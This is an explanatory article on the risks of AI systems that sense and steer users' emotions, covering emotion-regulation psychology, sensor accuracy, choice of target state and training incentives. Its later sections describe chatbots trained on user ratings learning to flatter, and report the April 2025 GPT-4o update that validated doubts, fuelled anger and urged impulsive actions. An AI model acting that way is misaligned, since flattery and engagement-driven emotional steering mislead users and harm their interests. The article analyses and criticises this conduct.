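# Risks of AI systems that continuously manage users' emotional states

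## Emotion regulation and what changes when a machine does it

Some AI systems estimate how a person feels and then act to change it. A chatbot may detect distress in a message and answer soothingly. A smartwatch program may detect a racing pulse and suggest slow breathing or dim the lights. A system manages a person's emotional state continuously when it repeatedly senses and acts to change how they feel, mostly without being asked each time.

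People constantly calm, cheer and provoke one another and themselves, and psychologists have studied this for decades. Their work supplies most of the vocabulary for describing how machines regulate emotions. It also has to supply much of the evidence, by analogy, because few researchers have tested a machine that carries out the whole process.

### Emotion, mood and affect

Affect, the broadest term, is how a person feels at a given moment. Researchers usually place it on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Dread, for example, is low in valence and high in arousal, while dejection is low in both.

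Emotions and moods are both kinds of affect. An emotion is fairly short and is about something, as fear might be about a dog. A mood lasts longer and is more diffuse, and Petrova and the psychologist James Gross add in *Emotion Regulation in Self and Others* that it is less likely to have an identifiable trigger. In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) borrows the American Psychiatric Association's comparison of mood to climate and emotion to weather.

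In the same article, Gross reviews the later view that emotions are useful, whereas psychologists had once treated them as disruptions. Emotions help people make decisions, prepare the body for fast action and give people information about how well their circumstances suit them. They also show others what someone is likely to do next. But emotions can fit a situation badly, which is usually why people want to change them.

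### Gross's process model

Emotion regulation is any attempt to change which emotions a person has, when and how strongly they occur, or how the person shows them. Gross's process model classifies these attempts by the stage at which they intervene in an emotion's development. An emotion develops in a cycle. A person in a situation attends to some part of it, judges what it means for their goals, and responds, and the response changes the situation.

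Suppose an employee's manager wants to discuss a failed project with her on Thursday, and by Wednesday evening she is full of dread. She can choose a different situation, by asking to settle the matter in writing or by spending the evening with a friend who makes her laugh. She can keep the meeting but change it, for example by sending the figures ahead so that nothing comes as a surprise. She can direct her attention elsewhere by watching a film. She can reinterpret the meeting as a chance to explain what went wrong rather than a verdict on her worth, which psychologists call reappraisal. Or she can leave the dread as it is and change her response, with slow breathing, a beta blocker or a carefully steady voice.

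The effects of regulating an emotion depend on where in the emotional process the regulation occurs. In *Emotion regulation*, Gross (2002) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a short film of an arm amputation. He asked some to think about it in a way that left them feeling nothing, asked others to hide their reactions, and let the rest simply watch. Those who reappraised the film felt less disgust, with no added strain on the body. Those who hid their reactions felt as much disgust as the people who just watched, and their sweat glands and circulation showed a stronger stress response. Gross concedes that people told to feel less may merely report feeling less, though he points to a replication that measured the startle reflex to a burst of noise. The result suggests that a machine that judges calm from a face or a voice could count a user who is hiding dread as successfully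 calmed.

Petrova and Gross place four decisions around the five entry points. The regulator identifies a gap between the present feeling and the desired one, selects a strategy, carries it out through a specific act, and monitors the result to decide whether to continue, switch or stop. In this scheme, regulation is neither good nor bad in itself. Gross gives the example that the strategies that let doctors work calmly can also quiet a torturer's sympathy for his victim. Whether regulation is good or bad also depends on the time frame, since a shy person who avoids parties feels relief that night but may end up isolated later.

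### When the regulator is someone or something else

Extrinsic regulation is the regulation of one person's emotions by someone or something else. Gross excluded it from his 1998 definition of emotion regulation, arguing that it mixed two potentially quite different sets of motives, goals and processes. *Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020) includes it, defining the subject as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". Extrinsic regulation is common in everyday life. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, participants reported trying to change another person's emotions in 36% of their social interactions.

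Gross's early worry still applies. When the employee calms herself, she feels the dread, judges it and wants it gone, whereas a partner who calms her has to guess what she feels. The partner also sets the goal, and Petrova and Gross note that this goal may come from beliefs about what the other person wants, or from the regulator's own interests, which can conflict with hers. Nozaki and Mikolajczak (2019), in *Extrinsic Emotion Regulation*, describe how each of the four decisions tends to fail. The regulator may misread the emotion, set the wrong goal, choose a strategy that does not suit the person (reappraisal, for instance, works poorly on very intense feelings), lack the confidence to follow through, or give up too early. A machine is unlikely to lack confidence, but the other failures apply directly to machines.

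Nozaki and Mikolajczak's definition requires that the regulator have the goal of changing someone's emotion. A friend who arrives happy and cheers up the room without meaning to is therefore not regulating anyone's emotions. Whether software can have goals in this sense is debatable. A simpler question is what target state people build or train the system to bring about, which may be a feeling or a behaviour used as a proxy for it. The behaviour can be a poor proxy. If developers train a chatbot to keep users talking, and soothing replies do that, the chatbot will soothe people even though nobody chose calm as the aim.

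Machines can take over more or less of the employee's emotion regulation. If she puts on a playlist to steady herself, she is using a tool to regulate her own emotions. *Digital Emotion Regulation on Social Media* (Verma, Islam and colleagues, 2023) calls this digital emotion regulation. She noticed the dread, picked the remedy and will judge whether it worked. If she asks a chatbot to help her calm down, she still notices the feeling and sets the goal, but the system picks the strategy and the words. If her watch registers a raised pulse and sends a breathing exercise she never asked for, the system also handles the detection, and its designers set the goal months earlier.

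Unrequested support of this last kind predates today's chatbots. *New Technologies for the Understanding, Assessment, and Intervention of Emotion Regulation* (Colombo, Fernández-Álvarez et al., 2019) describes Calm Mom, a phone app that tracked the skin's electrical activity and sent motivational messages or coping suggestions when the signal indicated high stress. Researchers call this a just-in-time intervention, meaning support that arrives when data suggest that the person needs it and can use it. The user agreed to it once, when installing the app, but it is less clear how far that consent covers a prompt on a bad evening a year later. The same doubt applies to a chatbot that adjusts its manner to a user's mood when she consults it about a budget.

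### Continuous management as a loop

A system that acts on its own initiative must make the regulator's four decisions repeatedly. It estimates the person's affect, compares the estimate with a target, acts, and observes the result to form its next estimate. Developers have begun to borrow explicitly from the psychology of emotion regulation. *ER-EDF* (2026) applies Gross's cycle to AI models that converse by voice, and argues that a model should recognise what the user feels and also choose how its reply will regulate those feelings.

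A small equation makes the loop easier to reason about. In it, valence runs from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible), and time moves in steps of, say, an hour.

next feeling = m + f × (present feeling − m) + push + shock

push = k × (target − estimated feeling)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | The person's usual level, to which feelings tend to return | 60 |
| f | The share of any departure from m that carries over to the next step, between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
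| shock | The effect of new events, in points up or down | 0 after the bad news |
| target | The level the system works towards | 70 |
| estimated feeling | The system's reading of the present feeling, right or wrong | 40 |
| k | How hard the system pushes for each point of gap; 0 means it does nothing | 0.3 |

Suppose the news of the meeting lowers the employee from 60 to 40. Without the system, she recovers half the drop in an hour and reaches 50. If the system reads her correctly, the push adds 0.3 × (70 − 40), or 9 points, and she reaches 59. If the system misreads her 40 as a 60, the push adds only 3 points and she reaches 53.

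With no further shocks she does not end up at the target. Her own tendency to return to 60 works against the push, and the two balance where

feeling = ((1 − f) × m + k × target) ÷ (1 − f + k)

which comes to 63.75 with these numbers. A constant misreading moves that resting point: if the system always reads her as 10 points lower than she is, it pushes too hard and she settles at 67.5.

The push also changes how long feelings last. Without the system, half of any departure survives to the next step. With it, the surviving share is f − k, or one fifth, for good news as well as bad. If a triumph raised her to 90, she would get a push of −6. A system built to hold someone at a steady level would behave this way, though a sensible designer would presumably switch it off above the target. Holding someone steady would also affect the measures that psychologists use for emotional change.

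The equation's most important limitation is that it holds m and f fixed, so she drifts back to 60 if the system stops. Months of management might raise a person's usual level, leave it unchanged, or weaken her own ability to recover so that f gradually rises, and only studies of people can show which happens.

The equation is an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a model of mood. Its first half resembles models by Kuppens and colleagues and by Oravecz and colleagues, cited in *Towards Human-Like Interaction (2026)*, in which affect changes continuously and tends towards each person's own baseline. The push is a standard control rule, made linear for convenience. The single scale also leaves out arousal, which matters in practice because an anxious person needs less of it and a dejected person needs more.

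### How many people use AI for emotional support

Survey figures depend on the question asked and who is counted. In September 2026, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) reported that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of those users consider the AI a friend. The survey asked about general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, so the habit extends beyond specialised companion apps. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news report on the survey, says half of the same users feel better after talking to AI when they are stressed or angry.

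*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study with a similar figure among adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The share was almost half among users in severe psychological distress, so the people with most at stake are over-represented. The highest figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation with data from 70 countries. *'We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands'* (Pillay, 2026) reports its finding that two-thirds of regular AI users seek emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters at least once a month. That figure does not apply to whole populations, because regular users are especially keen on AI, and it is also broad, because advice on sensitive matters covers many kinds of request.

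ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Pillay. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). But in a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, more people thought chatbots hurt those who use them for social and mental health support than thought they help, according to Yam's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026).

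In nearly all of this use, people ask a system for help or simply talk to it. None of the surveys measures how many people live with a system that manages their feelings without being asked.

### How much of the loop products close in late 2026

Products already on sale appear to provide the parts of the loop separately. *Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) points out that consumer wearables such as the Samsung Galaxy Watch and Fitbit devices already show their wearers stress-related measures. These devices estimate the wearer's state but do little to change it. Chatbots can respond in many ways but have little information about the user's state beyond the user's words. Voice may give them more, since Pillay reports that AI companies are investing in models that detect emotion in speech and respond to it. Companion chatbots, which are conversational AIs designed for an ongoing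 personal relationship with the user, add continuity from day to day, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep the user coming back.

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, up to June 2026, of research tools that use language models to help people track or regulate their feelings. Most of these tools also waited for the user to type or talk at a screen. Twenty-seven worked from text alone, and only three took in physiological signals. One exception is RageSense, which uses near-ultrasonic sound to detect rage in people playing mobile games and then sends a nudge without being asked.

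Affective Agent is the clearest design for a loop that runs by itself. Every five minutes, a small language model on the device receives a summary of the wearer's heart and skin signals, the context, and a record of what has helped before, and chooses whether to intervene, wait or abstain. In the version that Mun and colleagues built, an intervention changes the lighting, temperature or sound of the room, so the wearer doesn't have to respond or even notice. The system stores the outcome and uses it in later decisions. However, Mun and colleagues tested it only in simulation, training it on 14 synthetic users. In a real person, a raised pulse may come from a deadline, a flight of stairs or a cup of coffee.

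*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational agent, also called PAIR, that carried out most of the loop with 19 American adults over 14 days. Each session began with the participant describing an event. PAIR then estimated the person's emotional state, chose one of four strategy families from Gross's model, held a short conversation with matching voice, colour and avatar, and estimated the state again from the transcript. It carried notes on earlier errors and outcomes over to later sessions. It did not decide when to start a session. Participants started 55% of the 1,093 sessions, and the rest were morning and evening check-ins fixed by the study.

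In sessions that began with clearly unpleasant feelings, valence rose by 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, while in those that began pleasantly it hardly changed. Quan and colleagues had no comparison group, so the sessions may not have caused the rise. As the loop equation shows, people below their usual level tend to rise anyway. The typical session lasted under three minutes, which leaves little time for natural recovery, but low ratings also tend to be followed by higher ones by chance alone. Even a real rise would not be enough to show that people were regulating their emotions well, because *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* argues that immediate relief is not the same as good regulation.

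PAIR was weakest at the observing step. Its first estimates of valence correlated fairly well with participants' own reports (0.68), but its estimates of arousal correlated only weakly (0.24). After the conversation, it rated people's arousal about 1.1 points lower than they did. A system that stopped intervening as soon as it estimated that the user was calm would often stop too soon.

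## How systems estimate what a person feels, and how often they are wrong

No sensor measures a feeling directly. A camera records facial movements, a watch records the pulse, and a chatbot receives words. Software uses this data to estimate valence or arousal, usually after training on examples in which people also reported how they felt. Researchers have mostly tested this first step of the loop on its own, without a system that acts on the estimate. Their results therefore show how accurate the estimates can be, but not how living with a continuous system affects people.

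### Self-report as the yardstick

Measuring a system's accuracy requires a standard for what the person really felt, usually the person's own answer. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to rate their feelings at that moment. For *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025), students in the Netherlands rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from one to seven, four times a day for 85 days.

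These answers are flawed too. The average rating was 2.4, so many answers were near the bottom of the scale, and the typical student left about a third of the prompts unanswered. A single question also can't cover everything people mean by stress. *Self-Supervised Graph Representation Learning* (Ziogas and Hadjileontiadis, 2026) describes collecting such labels in daily life as notoriously difficult and prone to bias. Even so, asking people gets closer to what they feel than any sensor does, and researchers use sensors largely because people tire of being asked.

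*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 datasets of pulse and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Eight of them took their labels from the task, so data recorded during a stress test was labelled as stress whatever the participant felt. A model trained on such labels may learn to recognise when someone is taking a stress test rather than when they feel stressed.

### Heart rate and sleep

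A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and detects each heartbeat from the light that comes back. It then calculates heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes how one Garmin watch uses variability to estimate the balance between the nerves that prepare the body for action and those that calm it, and turns this into a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. The algorithm gives no score while the wearer is moving, to avoid counting exercise as stress.

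Siepe and colleagues gave their students this same watch, and the score barely moved with the students' answers. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's score rose by 0.026 of a standard deviation. Each extra point of reported stress on the seven-point scale went with a rise of half a point on the watch's 100-point scale, while the score changed by almost 19 points between morning and midday. The association between reported tiredness and Garmin's "body battery" score was slightly stronger, at 0.082. Results were similar with other time windows and methods of analysis.

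The watch's sleep data matched students' own ratings best. A night that a student rated one point better was about 20 minutes longer according to the watch, a standardised association of 0.26. But the watch gives only one sleep figure per night, which may help to explain a bad day but can't show how someone feels at a particular time of day.

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can estimate feelings from phone and wristband data. The study followed 282 students at a Korean university in three yearly rounds of about four weeks, and collected 53,139 answers alongside data from Fitbits and the students' own Android phones. Models then classified each moment as high or low in valence, arousal or stress. The accuracy measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect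 model scores 1.

| | Same people, later days | New people, same year | A different year's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Arousal | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |

These scores are poor, even though each comes from the best model for that case. In the third year, Zhang and colleagues also asked about specific feelings. Anger was the easiest to predict (0.673). The score for feeling depressed, which is presumably the most important feeling for a supportive system to detect, was 0.548. The models did not receive people's earlier answers as input, so a system that occasionally asked people how they felt might do better.

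Results look much better in the laboratory. In *From Stress to Affect* (2026), models distinguished high from low arousal correctly 54% to 79% of the time in people they had not trained on, depending on the model and the sensors. *egoEMOTION* (2025) used sensor-equipped glasses and other wearables during set tasks, and scored 0.77 for valence, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. The studies use different measures, so their scores can't be compared directly. Laboratory participants mostly sit still and watch clips chosen to provoke emotion, which creates clearer contrasts than ordinary life usually does.

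### Why the body and the report disagree

A racing heart is a sign of arousal, but it is a poor guide to whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), the psychologist Eiko Fried points out that a wearer whose heart speeds up could be afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused. One study summarised in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* found that the Garmin score was associated with fairly intense positive moods but not with highly aroused negative ones. A system that treated that score as a measure of distress would try to calm people who were enjoying themselves.

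The word "stress" can also mean either bodily strain or a feeling. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which heart rate and watch-measured stress stayed high after vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. The watch may have measured bodily strain that the wearers did not feel. If so, neither the watch nor the wearers were wrong, but only the wearers' answers described how they felt.

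These systems also make measurement errors, some of them perhaps deliberate. Garmin's stress formula is proprietary, and Siepe and colleagues found that its scores clustered at exactly 25, the highest value that still counts as "no stress". They speculate that the company wants to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. Another study in the scoping review found that heart rate alone tracked reported stress better than the computed stress score did.

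### What personal baselines fix

A model trained on one group of people often does worse on someone new, partly for physical reasons. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that readings depend on the device's position and the wearer's body shape and activity. Resting levels also differ, so a heart rate of 80 might be normal for one employee but a sign of alarm in a colleague whose resting rate is usually 58.

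Personal baselines deal with that last problem. Singh and colleagues rescaled each participant's signals against that participant's own range, so a high reading meant high for that person. Rescaling can't fix differences in the direction of the link between signals and feelings. In Siepe and colleagues' data, the link between felt stress and the watch's score averaged 0.49 points but varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.29. If those links are normally distributed, as the statistical model assumes, about a third of people get lower scores when they feel more stressed. The 0.026 figure already compares each student with their own average, so the link was that small even with personal baselines.

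Comparing a person's mood with her own baseline can also hide lasting distress. If she has been miserable for three months, misery is her baseline, and a system that flags unusual moments will flag little.

Learning each person's direction takes labelled examples from that person, which brings back the burden of asking them how they feel. Ziogas and Hadjileontiadis's method reduces that burden somewhat. On a week of data from 77 people, it used at most a quarter of the labels and was more accurate than training on all of them. Singh and colleagues are fairly hopeful about transfer between settings, because models trained on daily-life data had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 0.79 on laboratory data. Developers who start in a laboratory need their models to transfer in the other direction, from laboratory data to daily life.

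### Text and voice

Language models estimate feelings from what people write, and valence is usually easier to infer from wording than from a pulse. PAIR, the agent from the 14-day trial, worked from transcripts and estimated valence far better than arousal, perhaps partly because transcripts leave out pitch, pace and loudness.

It is less clear how well the models understand what they read. Liu and colleagues review one study in which GPT-4 outscored 89% of human participants on a written test of emotional understanding, and another in which language models grasped the subtleties of people's experiences less well than humans did. Newer models surely understand text better than GPT-4, but they still can't recover what a user leaves out, as when someone who is upset writes only "I'm fine." Liu and colleagues also warn that when a tool first converts heart or movement data into a written summary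 for the model, the summary loses detail and any mistake in it carries through to the reply.

Voice systems recover some of the sound that text leaves out. But *Closed-Loop Tracking and Regulation of Emotional Valence State From Facial Electromyogram Measurements* (Branco, Ehteshami and colleagues, 2022) notes that voices vary a good deal between people and that speakers can change them at will. A steady voice may therefore reflect an effort to sound calm. The same objection applies to reading emotion from faces, which has been debated for much longer.

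### The dispute over faces

Many emotion-reading products rest on the idea that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. Barrett et al. (2019), in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for six common emotions. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation. They also found that similar expressions accompany different emotions. This is a bigger problem for these products than the variation, because they have to infer the emotion from the expression.

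*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* supports the sceptics. It analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Facial expressions were even moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise. Viewers also judged a face differently when they could read the scenario beside it.

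By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 separate dimensions of what people said they felt. Many movements differed in strength between Japan and the West but were associated with similar experiences. *More than just smiling*, which looked at spontaneous expressions in natural settings, suggests that several positive emotions may have their own recognisable patterns of expression.

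Some of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three: what faces people make when they feel something, how well observers infer the feeling, and how observers react to a face regardless of what the person feels. Much of the research used posed faces, which can't show what people's faces do when they actually feel something. If software agrees with human raters about a posed smile, that shows only that it matches their judgment of the image.

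The LessWrong post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* sensibly points out that situations and facial expressions are correlated, but imperfectly, which is enough to refute both extreme positions. The large video study leaves little doubt that faces carry information. But it also found massive individual differences, and a pattern across tens of thousands of reactions can't be used to calculate how often a system would misread one woman who is trying to keep her face still on a video call with her manager.

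### A loop built on one facial muscle

Branco and colleagues tried to go beyond visible expressions by using the electrical activity of the zygomaticus, the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth. Electrodes can detect activity there even when an observer sees no change. The recordings came from an existing dataset in which 32 people watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated the valence of each.

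The method treats valence as a hidden quantity that changes every half second:

next valence = present valence + random drift + effect of events + control push

The system estimates valence from two features of the muscle signal. One is whether the muscle produced a burst of activity, which becomes more likely as valence rises. The other is the signal's strength, which is assumed to change linearly with valence. A filter combines both features with its previous estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. A controller then pushes valence up when the estimate is low or, in the opposite mode, down when it is high.

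Branco and colleagues used real muscle recordings and ratings but simulated everything in the loop. They built a virtual person from each participant's data and imitated the videos with a sum of sine waves. For the control push, the program added a number to the virtual person's valence rather than changing any real lighting or music.

In that simulation the controller worked, raising valence in the low periods and lowering it in the high ones. Branco and colleagues had already lost nine of the 32 participants to conflicting records, and they left six of the remaining 23 out of the statistics because the estimates barely differed between pleasant and unpleasant videos. A product would have people like those six among its customers. The pushes also carried over into later periods when valence needed no correction. Branco and colleagues attribute this to a controller that can pursue only one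 goal, but their equation also contributes. It is the loop equation with f set to 1, so nothing pulls valence back towards a usual level and a push never wears off.

The test was also easier than real life because the program generated the virtual person's muscle signals from the same equations that the filter used to read them. Signals from a real face may not follow those equations.

### What errors do to alarms

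Suppose a watch detects 80% of the moments when its wearer is distressed (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alarm in 80% of the others (its specificity). If the wearer is distressed 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 moments, the watch detects 80 of the 100 when she is distressed. It also gives false alarms in 180 of the other 900. So 80 of its 260 alarms, or about 31%, are correct.

If the watch checks every five minutes through a 16-hour day, as Affective Agent would, she gets about 50 alarms, of which about 35 are false. Catching more distress would help little, since even with perfect sensitivity only 36% of alarms would be right. Improving specificity would help far more, but it would have to reach 91% for half the alarms to be right.

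These assumptions are generous. Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.60 for valence in people whose data the model had been trained on. That corresponds to roughly 57% sensitivity and 57% specificity if the scores for moments of high and low valence follow bell curves of equal width. If distress is present in 10% of moments, about 13% of alarms would be correct, compared with 10% if the watch picked moments at random. This conversion is rough because the models were separating high from low valence, not detecting rare distress.

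Developers can reduce the effect of wrong detections by asking users to confirm them. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) describes EmBot, which lets users confirm or reject a detection before the chatbot discusses it. The 15 mental health experts who were shown EmBot wanted a cap on alerts and an explanation of what had triggered each one. They also worried that users might give a chatbot more authority because a sensor had prompted it. The study used simulated stress events, so how often EmBot's users would reject a detection is still unknown.

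### What errors do to a continuous loop

A false alarm is at least visible. In a loop that adjusts the room or the tone of a reply by small amounts, the errors go straight into how the person feels. The loop equation shows by how much. If events and sensor errors are random and independent from one step to the next, the spread of affect settles at

variance of affect = (variance of events + k² × variance of sensor error) ÷ (1 − (f − k)²)

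Take f = 0.5, events with a standard deviation of 10 points and a sensor error with a standard deviation of 15.

| | Standard deviation of affect |
|---|---|
| No system | 11.5 |
| k = 0.4, perfect sensor | 10.1 |
| k = 0.4, sensor error of 15 | 11.7 |
| k = 0.17, sensor error of 15 | 10.9 |

The system steadies her a little when its sensor is perfect. With the noisy sensor, she is slightly less steady than she would be without the system, and about a quarter of the variance in her feelings comes from its errors. A gentler push works better, and k = 0.17 is about the best value, but even that helps very little.

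This imaginary sensor isn't a bad one. Without the system running, its readings would correlate about 0.61 with her true feelings, not far below PAIR's 0.68 for valence and far above its 0.24 for arousal. Designers can reduce the noise by averaging readings over time, as Branco and colleagues did over ten seconds, but this makes the system slower to react. Random error cancels the system's steadying effect but doesn't change how much it raises her average. With a usual level of 60 and a target of 70, her feelings would still centre on 64.4.

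### If the estimates became accurate

Better sensors would shrink all these errors, but Prégent (2026) argues in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* that this would create a different problem. People use expressions to do things as well as to show what they feel. Someone can sincerely apologise while still irritated, using a lowered gaze and soft voice to commit himself to repairing the relationship before the irritation passes. If a device shows the other person that he is irritated, the apology may fail even though it was sincere. Clinicians who hide worry from frightened patients, and teachers who hide frustration from struggling students, would likewise lose the freedom to act well despite what they feel.

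Prégent argues that acts such as a nurse reassuring someone while anxious herself are protected because other people can only partly see what she feels. They have to interpret her feelings, can be wrong, and can ask. When people trust a system's readout, they accept it instead of interpreting and asking. Institutions might then start judging the nurse by her anxiety rather than by how well she reassured anyone, which Prégent calls affective auditing.

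Prégent argues that even if manners adapted to emotion detection, as they have to other losses of privacy, the new manners would not do the same job. If an apology counts only when a detector finds guilt, people can no longer take responsibility before they feel guilty. She concedes that exposing hidden malice could prevent harm, and she would accept closer scrutiny in narrow, high-stakes settings. Her case is philosophical, and no experiment has tested whether apologies would stop working in this way. People have long lived with friends and spouses who read them uncomfortably well, which may be a reason for doubt. But her argument requires only that people trust the detector, and they can come to trust it well before it is accurate. If a husband's phone used the detector in the example above, about two in three of its reports that his wife was distressed would be wrong.

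Most of Prégent's examples involve an audience, so a system that shows its estimates only to the user avoids much of the difficulty, but not all of it. If the employee writes her chatbot a calm message about Thursday's meeting, and the reply addresses the panic that the system inferred from her typing, she no longer decides whether it responds to her message or to her inferred feelings.

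## Who chooses the target state, and what training rewards

A system that read the employee's dread perfectly would still need a target state. The choice of target would greatly affect how it responds to her on the evening before her meeting.

| Target | Who sets it | What the system might do that evening |
|---|---|---|
| A more pleasant feeling | Usually the developer | Tell her that she did nothing wrong |
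| Calm | Usually the developer | Suggest slow breathing and an early night |
| Her stated goal, a good meeting | The employee | Go through the late figures with her, even if that worries her more |
| Time spent | The company running the system | Keep her talking about her manager |
| Purchases | The company or an advertiser | Offer a paid feature while she is upset |
| A composed worker | Her employer | Coach her to keep her voice steady |

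The employee sets only one of these targets herself. The two that seem kindest, pleasure and calm, can conflict, because excitement is pleasant but not calm. A system can also serve several targets at once, as when a companion app cheers her up and also earns more the longer she uses it.

### Why "more pleasant" is not a neutral default

People sometimes want to feel bad because it helps them do something, which psychologists call instrumental emotion regulation. In a 2008 experiment, Maya Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross told volunteers which computer game they would play and asked what music they wanted to hear and what memories they wanted to recall first. Those expecting to fight enemies tended to prefer music and memories that would make them angry, while those expecting to serve customers in a restaurant did not. Anger also improved performance in the fighting game but not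 in the restaurant game. Tamir had earlier found that people prone to worry often chose to recall worrying events before a demanding task.

These experiments show that people's own emotional targets vary with what they are about to do. A system that always aims for 70 on the valence scale would try to correct the employee's worry, even if that worry makes her check the figures. The experiments involved no machines, however, and a few minutes of anger before a game is very different from months of emotional management.

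Aiming for the user's own goal avoids that mistake but requires the system to know what that goal is. A user may want reassurance in the evening and wish the next morning that she had prepared instead. People also want feelings that are bad for them. Someone may want to stay furious with a former husband for years, and a system that pursued that goal would help them do so.

### Propping up a mood

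The loop equation shows why it matters whether the target is a feeling or a lasting change in the person. Take someone whose usual level is a rather low 50, with a target of 70, f = 0.5 and k = 0.4. Her feelings settle at

(0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × 70) ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 58.9

She gets near 59 within about two hours. But her feelings keep drifting back towards 50, so the system has to add 4.4 points every hour to hold her there. If it stops, she falls to 54.4 after one hour, 52.2 after two and 51.1 after three, and is soon back at 50.

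She ends up better off only if she has learned something in the meantime. If she has found a way of handling her work that raises her usual level to 55, she settles at 55. If she has learned to recover faster, f falls, and she still averages 50 but has shorter bad spells.

A company that measured her mood only while the system ran would see a nine-point rise but couldn't tell whether any of it would last. The drop in her mood after she cancelled could look like proof that she needs the product.

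### How ratings of single conversations reward pleasing replies

A chatbot can acquire a target state that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The models first learn from examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, they write replies to prompts, reward signals score those replies, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the models behave.

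Suppose the employee asks whether the failed project was her fault. One reply blames her manager. The other says that two of her figures were late and suggests how to bring this up on Thursday. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

| | Score from a careful grader | Score from users' thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the manager | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mentions the late figures | 0.8 | 0.6 |

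reward = (1 − w) × grader's score + w × users' score

Here w is the weight on users' ratings. At w = 0.5 the frank reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Above w = 0.6 the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it. Over many conversations, a slight preference among users can make the model habitually tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

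The timing of the rating makes this worse. She clicks thumbs up on Wednesday evening, when her relief is strongest and the meeting hasn't happened yet. If she arrives unprepared on Thursday, the score isn't lowered. In terms of the loop equation, the rating measures the push but not any change in her usual level.

Measuring whether people come back might not fix this. Jason Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), a Korean blog post, summarises a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University. They found that 11 models took users' side more often than people did, by 49 percentage points on Lee's reading of the figures. In an experiment with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering AI made participants more trusting of it and keener to use it again, but less willing to apologise.

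### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In late April 2025, the company released an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of past chats also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

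According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. A user who arrived angry could therefore leave angrier and still be pleased with the conversation. Training had rewarded something closer to agreement than to pleasant feeling.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' ratings. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT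 changes over time.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes the fault as a system learning to please the customer immediately rather than to help. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry had the problem and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### What has changed since

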